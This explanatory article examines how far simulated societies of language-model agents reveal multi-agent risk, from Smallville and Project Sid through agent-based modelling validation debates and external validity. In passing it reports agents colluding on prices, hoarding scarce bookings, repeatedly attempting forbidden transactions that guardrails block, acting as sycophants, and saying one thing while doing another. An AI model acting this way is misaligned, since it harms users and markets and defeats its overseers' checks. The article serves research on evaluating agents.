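# What simulated societies of language model agents can validly reveal about multi-agent risk

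## What are simulated societies of AI agents, and what are they said to show?

In a simulated society of AI agents, researchers place several programs that run on language models in an artificial setting, such as a market, a small town or an office, and let them interact over many turns. The researchers record outcomes such as which prices the programs set, how far a piece of news travels, and whether a shared fishery collapses. Some run these simulations to learn about people, with each program standing in for a person. Others want to learn about the programs themselves, because companies now deploy AI systems that shop, trade and write software, and those systems have begun to interact. Reported results include sellers that divide a market between them, groups that settle on a common convention, and simulated governments that start arms races.

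The approach descends from agent-based modelling, in which social scientists write simple rules for each member of an artificial population and study the pattern the whole population produces. The agents in these older models exchanged abstract signals and knew nothing beyond their rules. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues point out that agents built on language models bring background knowledge of the world and communicate in ordinary language, so a researcher can read how a group got from one state to the next.

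### How a language model becomes an agent

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with code around it that lets it observe, remember and act. The model by itself only takes in text and produces text. It keeps no record from one call to the next, and it cannot open a file or move a piece on a board. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", their word for the surrounding code. Many researchers say "scaffold" instead, a term that usefully covers everything around the model, including its instructions, memory, tools and place in the turn order. For example, if the model outputs a request to search for flights, the scaffold runs the search, pastes the results into the next prompt and calls the model again. The loop continues until the task ends, with no person stepping in.

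The scaffold strongly affects what an agent does. The company Altera tested this in *Project Sid* (2024), a report on agents that play the building game Minecraft. Agents with Altera's full scaffold collected an average of 17 kinds of item in half an hour. They collected fewer when the researchers removed one module, which compares an action's expected result with its actual result. Results from a simulated society therefore depend on the scaffold as well as the model, and may differ with another team's scaffold.

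### One turn, step by step

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, break a turn into five steps. The simulator settles what each agent can see, and then picks the agents that may act. Those agents act. Their memories change, and finally the setting changes. In slightly simplified notation, an agent's action is a random draw,

a ~ P( · | o, m; ℓ),

where o is what the agent observes, m is its memory, and ℓ is the configuration of the model: its version, its prompt template and its tools. Because the action is a draw, the same society can take a different course on a second run.

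The best-known example is Smallville, a cartoon town of 25 agents described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Each agent started from a one-paragraph biography that gave its job and relationships. (The researchers warn that verbs such as "decide" are shorthand when applied to these agents and don't imply human-like agency.) One agent, Isabella Rodriguez, works in a café. At each time step, the scaffold gives this agent short sentences about its surroundings, such as that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, or that the refrigerator is empty. The scaffold also stores each sentence, with the time, in a list called the memory stream.

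The stream soon outgrows what a prompt can hold. The scaffold therefore scores every memory and passes only the highest-scoring ones to the model:

score = recency + importance + relevance.

The scaffold rescales recency, importance and relevance to between 0 and 1 and weights them equally. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time since the scaffold last retrieved the memory, so after a day without retrieval it is about 89% of its original value before rescaling. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory forms; it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date. For relevance, the scaffold turns the memory and the current situation into vectors and measures how closely their directions match.

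Two or three times per simulated day, the scaffold also triggers a "reflection". The model receives the agent's 100 most recent memories, generates three broad questions about them and then draws conclusions, which the scaffold adds to the stream as new memories. Reflections changed behaviour, for example when the researchers asked one agent, Klaus, which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with. Without reflections, Klaus chose the dormitory neighbour he met most often, though only in passing, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

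The model uses the selected memories to write one sentence describing the agent's current action, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails". The game engine converts the sentence into movement and updates nearby objects, for example by marking a bed as occupied or a refrigerator as empty. Other agents in the area receive these changes at the next step. Researchers can also change an object's state directly. When they set Isabella's stove to "burning", the agent went to turn it off and remade breakfast.

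Other teams build the parts differently. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of cooperation under survival pressure, gives its agents little more than a log of past actions. In *Emergence World*, by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), each agent has three separate memory systems and more than 120 tools. Whatever the design, the researchers must decide what each agent sees and which agent moves first. Li and Tao argue that such choices, which many teams treat as engineering details, can dominate the outcome.

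### The main kinds of simulation

The most controlled simulations are games with fixed payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In simulated markets, agents have a product to sell or a budget to spend, and they set prices or bid. In crisis games, each agent runs a country and chooses among diplomatic and military moves. In open-ended towns like Smallville, agents have no set task, and researchers look for whatever social patterns appear. In simulated work teams, by contrast, the designers assign roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer, and measure how well the team finishes a job.

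The towns attracted the most attention at first. In Smallville, Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and another, Maria, a crush on Klaus, but scripted nothing further. Over two simulated days, the agents passed on invitations and decorated the café, Maria invited Klaus, and five agents turned up at the right time. *Project Sid* was much larger, with single societies of 50 to 100 agents and groups of societies with 500 to 1,000. Altera reported that the agents took up specialised jobs, followed and changed collective rules, and spread a religion.

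Altera also described a fault in its agents that an observer could easily mistake for deception. Each agent runs several modules at once, and their outputs can conflict. When another agent asks for a pickaxe, the chat module may reply "Sure thing!" while the action module sends the agent off exploring. The agent that asked then tries to mine with a tool it does not have. This happens because the scaffold generates speech and action in separate calls to the model. Altera's remedy was a central module whose decisions shape both.

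Later platforms are even larger. AgentSociety places over 10,000 agents in a simulated city with jobs, transport and shops, and OASIS, a social media simulator, supports up to a million. However, van Duijn and colleagues note that many agent actions in OASIS involve no call to a language model, and that only some of the agents are active at any time.

*Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) shows that size also changes what an experiment tests. In one test population of agents following simple rules, each victim of selfish behaviour told four randomly chosen others. When the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions reached by relevant gossip fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and gossip's effect on behaviour almost disappeared. The agents responded to gossip exactly as before but seldom received any. A record visible to all agents kept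 the share near 0.93. A simulated town of 25 that polices itself by gossip is therefore weak evidence about a platform with a million members.

### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Interest in these simulations has grown as more agents have come into use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used, highly autonomous products. When the actions of such agents affect one another, the agents form a deployed multi-agent system, even if no one designed them as a group. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

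*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard taxonomy of multi-agent failures. It sorts them by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. For example, two self-driving cars may both try to clear the road for an ambulance behind them, but block it because one pulls right and the other left. Hammond and colleagues produced this failure experimentally by training one language model on American rules for yielding and another on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

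They use **conflict** broadly, to mean any case in which agents with partly different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. In their hypothetical example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for the user, but if everyone's assistant does it, nobody can find a table and the restaurants sit half empty.

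**Collusion** is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, typically between sellers who ought to compete. In a real case, German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and investigators found that margins over the wholesale price rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. This shows that deployed algorithms can push prices up, but that software was far simpler than a language model agent, so we can't tell from this case whether today's agents would do the same.

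Better models may solve only some of these problems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing a goal that clashes with the common good. Having each agent serve its own user faithfully is not enough either, since the restaurant assistant already does that.

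### Two uses of the same simulation

Researchers put simulated societies to two uses, and the same run can serve either.

In human-target use, the agents are stand-ins for people. Teams have used AgentSociety to explore the effects of a universal basic income and of a hurricane, experiments that nobody could run on a real city. Such simulations are appealing partly because of how well single agents can imitate single people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a project in which researchers interviewed 1,000 people in depth and built an agent from each interview. The agents then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Because people do not repeat their own answers perfectly, the researchers compared each agent's accuracy with how well the person reproduced those answers two weeks later. The agents were 85% as accurate as the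 people. This figure is for individuals filling in a form alone, and is little evidence of how a thousand such agents would interact.

In AI-target use, the agents are studied as samples of how AI agents behave, so it doesn't matter whether they resemble people. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) proposed a field of study for this. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, go further and argue that groups of agents deserve study as societies of a new kind. They require that members have objectives of their own, live under common rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over time. Agents that each seek profit in a market can meet the first condition, but a planner, a programmer and a reviewer that write one piece of software cannot, because they serve a single goal. Smallville also falls short of this standard, and Lee and colleagues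 hold that no existing system meets it. The definition is too narrow for studying risk, because companies deploy work teams, which can miscoordinate badly whether or not they count as societies.

Using a simulation to study people requires different evidence from using it to study AI. To support a claim about people, the Valentine's party has to be compared with how real invitations spread. It is already a record of what AI agents did, so the doubt about using it to study AI is whether they would do the same anywhere else.

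GovSim, a set of resource-sharing games that Hammond and colleagues discuss, illustrates that doubt. In these games, language model agents fish from a common lake, graze a common pasture or manage pollution. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models tested, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. Assistants booking a city's restaurant tables might not use them up as fast, because they might run on newer models with other scaffolds, and their users could complain or switch them off. Control differs too. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that in a simulated town one party runs every agent and the engine that enforces the rules, whereas a real purchase may involve a buyer's agent and a seller's agent from separate organisations, with no party that controls both or is trusted by both. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match deployment.

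## When does an agent-based model explain anything?

Agent-based modellers disagreed about what a successful run proves long before language models existed. Their agents followed short, explicit rules, so critics could see exactly what a model assumed. The standards that came out of those disagreements are a good starting point for judging simulations of language model agents.

### Growing a pattern from individual behaviour

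Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, made the boldest claim for the method. To explain how a social pattern arises, Epstein argued, a researcher must show how varied individuals with limited information could produce it by interacting locally, with nobody directing the whole. The researcher does this by growing the pattern, such as a market price, a social norm or an unequal distribution of wealth, in an agent-based model. Epstein's motto was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." In logical notation, for every pattern x,

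not G(x) → not E(x),

where G(x) means that someone has grown x in a model and E(x) means that someone has explained how x emerged.

Epstein rejects the converse, G(x) → E(x), which would mean that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. Rules that produce the pattern have what he calls generative sufficiency, which makes them only a "candidate explanation". His example is a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing picture of a fern. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, but no real fern grows that way. Epstein (2023) repeats in *Inverse Generative Social Science* that "generative sufficiency is a necessary but not sufficient condition for explanation".

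Even the claim that growing a pattern in a simulation is necessary to explain it is open to dispute. The blog post *ABM fundamentalism* cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who attributed industrial accidents to features of organisations such as poor supervision and muddled communication. Researchers in this tradition compare cases and trace each failure to its causes, and they can rule out rival explanations, such as operator error, without simulating anything. Epstein could reply that his motto covers only how patterns form, and that knowing which organisations have accidents is different from knowing how the actions of their staff combine to cause one.

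He also argues on practical grounds that during the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could calculate what share of a population needed vaccination, but could not use their equations to work out how to persuade frightened or misinformed individuals to accept it. This is a good reason to model individuals when a policy depends on their decisions, but it doesn't show that every social explanation needs such a model.

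### Schelling's segregated neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known agent-based model around 1970. His model places agents of two colours on a board with some empty squares. An agent moves to an empty square if the share of its neighbours that match its colour is below its threshold. This repeats until no agent moves.

Suppose each agent moves when fewer than 30% of its neighbours share its colour. An agent with three neighbours of its own colour out of eight (37.5%) stays. If one of those three moves away and leaves an empty square, the share drops to two out of seven, or about 29%, so the agent moves too. Its move lowers the share for nearby agents of its colour, and some of them then move as well. The board ends up divided into large blocks of a single colour, even though every agent would have stayed in an evenly mixed neighbourhood.

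Schelling's result is a counterexample to the belief that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice. Rossiter, Noble and Bell (2010), in *Social Simulations*, class this as a test of theory, because it works out what an assumption implies without data about a real city. If someone measured how real residents feel about their neighbours and used the model to predict where those residents live, that would be a test against the world and would need statistical measures of fit.

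### Equifinality

The board cannot show why any real city is segregated, because strong prejudice or redlining (lenders' refusal to offer mortgages in certain districts) could produce the same map. Modellers call this equifinality, meaning that different mechanisms produce the same overall pattern.

A little probability theory shows how much this limits Epstein's method. If two mechanisms, M₁ and M₂, make a pattern D equally likely, then

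P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = P(M₁) / P(M₂).

When several mechanisms would all produce a pattern, observing it does not change their relative odds. A close match with the data can only rule out mechanisms that would not have produced the pattern.

For example, Epstein and the modeller Robert Axtell simulated the ages at which Americans retire. Their model fitted best when 10% of the agents calculated the ideal age, 5% chose at random and 85% copied the people they knew. The fit alone is poor evidence that 85% of Americans choose when to retire by copying others, since a different mixture of motives might produce the same ages. Epstein accepts that researchers would have to study how individuals decide, and suggests psychology experiments as one way to choose between rival models. Researchers who control the agents can also remove a suspected cause and run the model again, as some teams now do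 with groups of language model agents.

### The Artificial Anasazi

The Artificial Anasazi project, which Epstein helped run, tried to reproduce an actual history, whereas Schelling's board represents no particular place. The Anasazi, also called Ancestral Puebloans, farmed maize in Long House Valley in Arizona. The model covers the years from 800 to about 1300, when they left the valley. Archaeologists have long puzzled over why they left, and the team asked whether the environment alone could explain it.

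Much of the model consists of data. The team used tree rings and other evidence to reconstruct the valley's groundwater, soils and droughts, and to estimate how much maize each hectare could have yielded each year. They placed simulated households where the real ones had stood in AD 800. For each year, the program works out every household's harvest and applies simple rules that determine whether the household stays, moves, splits or dies out. The team based characteristics such as lifespan and food needs on studies of historic Pueblo groups and other subsistence farmers.

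The first version reproduced the main turning points in the population, including a crash around 1300, but it had far too many people. When the team adjusted the households to bring the numbers down, the population collapsed too early. In a second version, published in 2002, they let households differ in when they began to have children, split and died, and they let harvests vary more. They then calibrated the model, which means that they set its parameters so that its behaviour fitted data from the target, here the archaeological record. One of their measures of misfit was

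L₁ = Σ |sₜ − hₜ|,

the sum over all periods t of the gap between the simulated number of households, sₜ, and the historical number, hₜ. Even the best run had too many households early on, and some remained in the valley after the real ones had gone.

The first version also had that last failure. Epstein infers from it that if the land could still have fed some people, social institutions or other cultural factors probably contributed to the departure. This is a reasonable use of the model, because the simulated valley could have emptied under the model's rules but did not.

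The successes are harder to interpret. The team tuned the second version to the same population record they compared it with. They also fed in the harvest history, and any rule that makes households multiply in good years and leave or die in bad ones will tend to produce a population that follows the harvests. When Marco Janssen rebuilt the model in 2009, he found that the fit depended mainly on two parameters that adjust how many people the valley could support. The households' behaviour improved the fit only modestly. Most of the match therefore came from the reconstructed environment, and we can learn little from it about how the Anasazi made decisions.

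### Possible explanations and the search for rivals

The Anasazi model is also the test case for the main philosophical objection to Epstein's programme. In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, Grüne-Yanoff argues that such models usually offer only possible explanations. He compares the Anasazi model with a simulation of a car crash, which divides the car into small cells and calculates the damage from each cell's measured properties and thoroughly tested laws of motion. The crash simulation can explain why a windscreen cracked because there is good evidence for all of these inputs.

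Nobody has evidence that Anasazi households followed the model's rules. The Anasazi left no documents about how they made decisions. Living small-scale farming societies differ widely in how they share and cooperate, so one is a poor guide to another, and experiments with living people have the same weakness. The model also applies a single set of rules to first settlement, crowding, decline and collapse, although people may behave differently in each. The model's good fit doesn't show that its rules are right, because many other rules would fit just as well. The modellers got similar results when they replaced households with individuals.

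Grüne-Yanoff adds that better experiments would not fix the method. He argues that they would have to cover every relevant social condition to support the rules, and researchers could then get the answer from the experiments without a simulation. This goes too far, because engineers test samples of steel without testing every possible crash, and they still need a simulation to work out how a car's parts behave together. He is more convincing when he observes that behavioural experiments have so far produced findings about particular situations and no general laws comparable to the laws of motion.

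Showing one possible way a phenomenon came about explains little, because it has a great many possible causal histories. Grüne-Yanoff thinks that agent-based models instead contribute what he calls a possible functional analysis, which is an account of how a society's ability to do something could break down into simpler abilities of its members.

Epstein's position is closer to this than the dispute suggests, since he too treats a successful model as a candidate. He welcomes having several candidates, and points out that hurricane forecasters routinely run several models side by side. In *Inverse Generative Social Science*, he proposes searching for rival models deliberately. Researchers start from the pattern and search for rules that would produce it, instead of writing rules and seeing what they produce. They specify the building blocks that a rule may contain, the permitted ways of combining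 them, and a measure of how close the result comes to the target. An evolutionary algorithm generates many rules, discards those that score badly, and mutates the rest or combines parts of them. It repeats this until it meets a preset stopping condition.

One team applied the procedure to Schelling's problem in reverse, searching for rules that would keep neighbourhoods mixed. The building blocks included the share of neighbours of the agent's own colour, the neighbourhood's average age, its distance from the agent's present home and how often the agent had moved before. The best rule gave each possible home the value

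value = −(tendency to move) / (share of own colour).

The winning rule scored 0.305 on a measure of mixing whose maximum is one third. The runner-up, a much longer formula, scored 0.226, and Schelling's original rule scored 0.061. Epstein remarks that he would not have thought of the winning rule himself. This is an advantage of automated search, because a modeller who writes rules by hand finds only mechanisms that already seem natural.

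The search makes equifinality visible by producing a whole family of rules that fit, but researchers must still find out which of them resembles what real people do. Some of the rules are not promising descriptions of how people behave. When another team searched for rules that would reproduce drinking habits in New York State, the one that fitted best contained three nested square roots.

### How modellers test a model

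The weakest test is face validity, which is whether a model looks plausible to a human judge. It can catch gross errors, but it assesses only the model's output. Epstein imagines a soprano and a perfect recording of her voice behind a screen. No listener can tell them apart, but the recording does not help explain how humans sing. He argues that, in the same way, a language model's fluent English does not help explain how infants learn grammar.

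Calibration adjusts a model's parameters so that its output matches data. A good match is weak evidence for the model when it has many adjustable parameters, because such a model can fit many different patterns even if its assumptions are wrong.

A better test is to validate the model on data that the modellers did not use. They often calibrate the model on part of their data and test it on the rest. This test is less strict if they have already seen the reserved data, because they can adjust the model until it passes or publish only the models that pass. The strictest version uses data that nobody had when the modellers finished their work, such as the result of the next election.

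The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues developed another approach, which requires a model to reproduce several patterns at once. Many mechanisms can produce any one pattern, but far fewer can produce three to five different ones together. Axtell, for example, required his model of how companies form to match the distribution of company sizes in the United States, the distribution of their growth rates, and the way growth rates vary less among larger companies. He knew of no other theory that met all his requirements. Requiring several patterns is the most direct answer to equifinality, although more than one mechanism may still fit them all.

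Modellers also test robustness, which is whether a finding persists when details that should not matter change. They run the model many times with different random numbers and vary its parameters. Varying the rules is harder. It is clear what counts as a small change to a number, but Epstein argues that nobody has a useful measure of a small change to a rule. For example, moving one symbol turns "3 + 4 = 7" into the meaningless "3 + = 47". Audits of simulations that use language models face a similar problem, because a prompt is a kind of rule and a slight rewording may not be a small change to that rule.

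Finally, other researchers can rebuild a model from its published description. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, recount that attempts to rebuild older agent-based models almost always failed, and that some published findings turned out to be software bugs. A successful rebuild shows that the results follow from the stated rules, but not that the rules are true of anything. It can still help researchers assess the rules, as Janssen's did by revealing where the Anasazi fit came from.

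### Seven purposes

Few models need to pass all these tests. Validation means testing whether a model represents its target accurately enough for a stated purpose, so the purpose determines which tests matter. Methodologists in social simulation distinguish seven purposes.

| Purpose | What researchers use the model for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Anticipating data that they do not yet have | Election forecasts |
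| Explanation | Tracing a possible causal chain from a set-up to an observed outcome | How Balinese temples coordinate irrigation |
| Description | Representing what matters in one particular case | A British water-pumping station during a crisis |
| Theoretical exposition | Working out how a set of mechanisms behaves in general | How extremists influence a population across many versions of an opinion model |
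| Illustration | Making an idea clear through an example | Schelling's board |
| Analogy | Thinking informally about something else | A tournament of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, as a way to think about how cooperation evolves |
| Social learning | Building a shared understanding within a group | Herders and foresters in Thailand who modelled their land together |

Researchers can check a model's claims directly against observations only when its purpose is prediction, explanation or description. A model that succeeds at one purpose may be useless for another, so each new use has to be justified separately. In 1972, for instance, the Club of Rome published a simulation that illustrated how delayed feedback between population, industry and resources could end in collapse. Many readers criticised it as a forecast, although the book warned that its graphs were not exact predictions.

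A case from the Cévennes in southern France shows how to handle a change in a model's purpose. Researchers had built a model to support a role-playing game about pine trees spreading over pastures. The farmers who played the game then asked to use the model to plan how to manage their land. The model was never meant for such decisions, so the researchers designed a new version with finer spatial detail.

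### How well have researchers validated simulations with language models?

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how well the new simulations meet these standards. They searched a large database of publications in March 2025, followed up references, and kept 35 studies in which several language model agents interact and the researchers aim to reproduce human social behaviour. One person classified all the studies, so some of the counts below might differ slightly with a second reader.

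As their main method of validation, 14 studies compared the results loosely with well-known social patterns, such as echo chambers. Another 12 relied on judges, who might be experts, paid online workers or other language models. A further 12 compared the output with data from people, such as social media posts or the results of earlier experiments. Two used comparisons with other models, and one tested internal consistency. (These numbers add up to more than 35 because some studies had more than one main method.)

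Of the 35 studies, 15 used only subjective tests, and 22 relied mainly on them. Larooij and Törnberg count the loose comparisons with social patterns as subjective, since the researchers decide whether the resemblance is close enough. They are most critical of studies in which one language model judges whether another's output is plausible, because such judges tend to favour their own text. Human judges are not much better, as untrained people struggle to recognise text written by AI. In the preprint of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they add that researchers can easily design a test that even poor output will pass, for instance by showing judges a text on its own instead of beside a human one.

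The studies that used human data did better, but many tested the wrong thing. To study how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network, a team needs agents that share and respond to posts as people do. Several teams instead checked whether the agents' posts read like human posts. Researchers who compared behaviour sometimes found important differences. The social media simulator OASIS reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike influences later ones, but the effect was stronger among the agents than among people. A judge who checked only whether the agents seemed to follow the herd would have missed this difference.

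Most of the studies also reported a single run, even though the output of a language model varies from one run to the next. Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg describe a modest simulation in which 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps. That makes 100,000 calls to the model. With 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) going in and 100 coming out on each call, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, or $100 with a more capable one. To try ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions of every combination, a team needs 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives the higher figure as half a million dollars, but this does not follow from its own prices.)

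Larger budgets would not remove the other difficulties. Researchers can read and change Schelling's rule, but they cannot tell from a language model's billions of parameters why it produced one action and not another. Language models that play members of a social group often exaggerate stereotypes, which is a serious problem when the agents stand in for people. A simulated society may also display a famous effect simply because the model was trained on social science papers that describe it. This undermines the most common test in the review, since a model that repeats the literature will closely match well-known social patterns.

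For these reasons, Larooij and Törnberg think that language models may make the old problem of validation worse. Researchers could trust a traditional model if it was carefully calibrated to a real case or so simple that its mechanism was obvious. Simulations with language models are too opaque to meet the second condition, and few have been calibrated this carefully. Larooij and Törnberg even suggest that these simulations can contribute neither theoretical insights nor empirical findings, although they also recommend them for generating ideas and allow that they might prove reliable in narrow, well-tested settings. The milder conclusion fits the evidence better, because the OASIS comparison did produce an empirical finding, even though it measured a gap between agents and people. The criticisms also concern only simulations of human society, because the review excluded studies of agents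 that work together to complete a task.

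## What changes when the thing being studied is AI and not people?

Some faults in a simulation of people are not faults when the target is AI. For example, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* that models trained to be helpful and harmless may refuse to act out aggression or conflict. A researcher who uses them to study how people become radicalised may underestimate the danger. But deployed agents usually run on models with the same kind of safety training, so a researcher studying how aggressive those agents are should leave it in.

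Lack of variety is a similar case. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares people with GPT-4 in a number-guessing game. The model favoured the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often. Wu and colleagues call this tendency the "average persona" and argue that it limits what we can learn about human society from such simulations. But if thousands of deployed trading agents run on one model, they may really be this uniform, and adding human variety to the simulation would hide that uniformity.

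### The argument from sameness of model

The strongest argument for using these simulations to study AI is that a simulated agent can run on the same model as a deployed one, which makes it a sample of the target. Both examples depend on this argument. It also answers Grüne-Yanoff's main objection to the Anasazi model, that nobody had evidence that real households followed the simulated households' rules. Researchers who study AI can put the real model into the simulation, much as a crash test uses a real car, even though they cannot read the model's rules.

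A simulation that uses the same model as a deployed agent matches only one part of that agent's set-up. The instructions, tools, memory and everything the agent observes can all differ. These also need to be realistic, just as a crash test needs a realistic speed and obstacle.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much the scaffold affects a model's safety scores. The study tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one with several agents, each changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and merges the answers.

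Some individual effects were much larger than these averages. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Someone who generalized from Opus alone would have predicted the wrong direction for Llama.

Part of the explanation is that map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so the separate calls answered an open question instead. The scaffold had changed the test, and the models' underlying safety may not have changed at all. Gringras used single questions, not societies, but a simulated society also passes text between calls and can lose information in the same way.

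Giving agents working tools can also change how safely they behave. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used a simulation of financial transactions to compare models that could only write text with the same models using working tools. The prompts and policies stayed the same, but the models' safety changed substantially. The study also recorded separately what agents said, what they attempted and what took effect, because a guardrail can block a forbidden transaction while the agent keeps attempting it. A simulation that records only completed transactions could make such an agent look safe, and the agent might then do harm in a deployment with weaker guardrails.

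How serious a mismatch is depends on what a study claims to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a limit on how much text an agent may process. A tight limit makes the measurement wrong if the study claims to measure what the model can do. If the claim is about one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the measurement may be right but not hold for deployments with a larger budget.

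### When does a result carry over?

The second of these problems concerns external validity, the extent to which a finding holds outside the setting researchers studied. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes a standard definition, under which external validity is about whether a causal relationship holds "over variation in persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes", and no experiment can guarantee that it will.

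Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers usually discuss the subject as a list of threats, because a scientist who cites threats looks prudent. They prefer to state the assumptions under which a result does carry over. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, then

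P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z),

where the sum runs over all age groups z. The term P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y in age group z when the researchers impose treatment x, and it comes from Los Angeles. P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group. In words, the researchers keep the effect for each age group and change the weights.

The formula can fail if z is only a stand-in for the real cause. Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, and that skill tends to increase with age but has no effect on how people respond. The Los Angeles result then needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older, but not if they only learn languages younger. The data on skills can look the same in both cases, so researchers need to know why the two cities differ. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a diagram of causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between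 the two places. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means claiming that it works the same way in both. If every mechanism is marked, researchers can't learn anything about the new place from the experiment.

The same reasoning works for agents, but it has to be applied to whole groups of them, because agents in the same group affect one another. Suppose that letting sellers see each other's prices raises prices by 10% in simulated markets where every seller runs on model A, and by 2% where every seller runs on model B. If 30% of real markets contain only A and 70% only B, the predicted average rise is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. This calculation cannot predict what happens in markets that contain both models, so researchers would have to simulate those separately.

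For any finding about agents, then, we need to ask whether the causes in the simulation are also present in the target, and whether anything there cancels their effects. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) gives an example of cancellation. The sexes of a couple's first two children influence whether they have a third. Researchers with census data from many countries and years could usually predict the size of this effect elsewhere. But in a country that strictly enforced a two-child limit, the effect would be zero, however similar the families were. Similarly, if restaurants charged a deposit for each booking, AI assistants might stop booking every table in town, even though their users would still want to keep their options open.

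Munger doubts that Pearl and Bareinboim's method is usable, because its assumptions are "so stringent as to be useless" in practice. That is probably right if the aim is an exact number for a real market, since companies rarely publish their agents' instructions. Their diagram is still useful because it makes researchers state which differences they are ignoring.

### What has to match

For groups of AI agents, the differences most likely to matter are in the model and its version, the scaffold, the interests the agents serve, the rules of interaction, the mix and number of agents, the consequences of their actions, the duration, and the role people play. Gringras's results for Opus and Llama show why the model and scaffold have to match. A study needs several models to support a claim about AI agents in general, so a rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic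 General-Purpose AI* (2026) checks for a representative sample of model families, sizes or versions.

Deployed agents often serve people whose interests clash. Lee and colleagues point out that agents acting for wealthy users might take all the scarce appointment slots on a booking platform. They say the agents in Smallville shared cooperative goals. A simulated booking platform with agents like those would probably not show the problem, even if its agents used the same model as the deployed ones.

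The rules of interaction can cause or prevent a failure. In a prediction market, where traders bet on future events, Lee and colleagues imagine agents that copy the earliest bets and drown out minority views. They suggest that the operator could publish the overall positions after a delay. Copying found in a simulated market that shows every bet immediately might not occur in a real market with a delay.

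The mix of agents matters because some users will have better agents than others. *Guardrails Between Agents* summarises Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which agents running on Claude models bought and sold real goods for 69 of the company's employees over one week and closed 186 deals. The people whose agents ran on stronger models got better outcomes, and those with weaker agents did not notice. A simulation in which all agents use the same model could not have revealed this.

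A different mix of agents also changes what each agent reads. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) requires the inputs in a test to represent those in deployment. In a society of agents, other agents write many of those inputs, so replacing half the agents changes the inputs on which the rest are tested. The number of agents matters too, as the gossip experiment described earlier showed. Lee and colleagues note that many simulations of competing sellers contain only two.

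Laboratory experiments in economics are a useful comparison on the question of real consequences. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) argue that people's choices depend not only on the money at stake but also on scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, and how researchers select participants and tasks. Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics* explains that, because laboratory sums are small, Levitt and List expect such experiments to overstate how generous people are when more is at stake.

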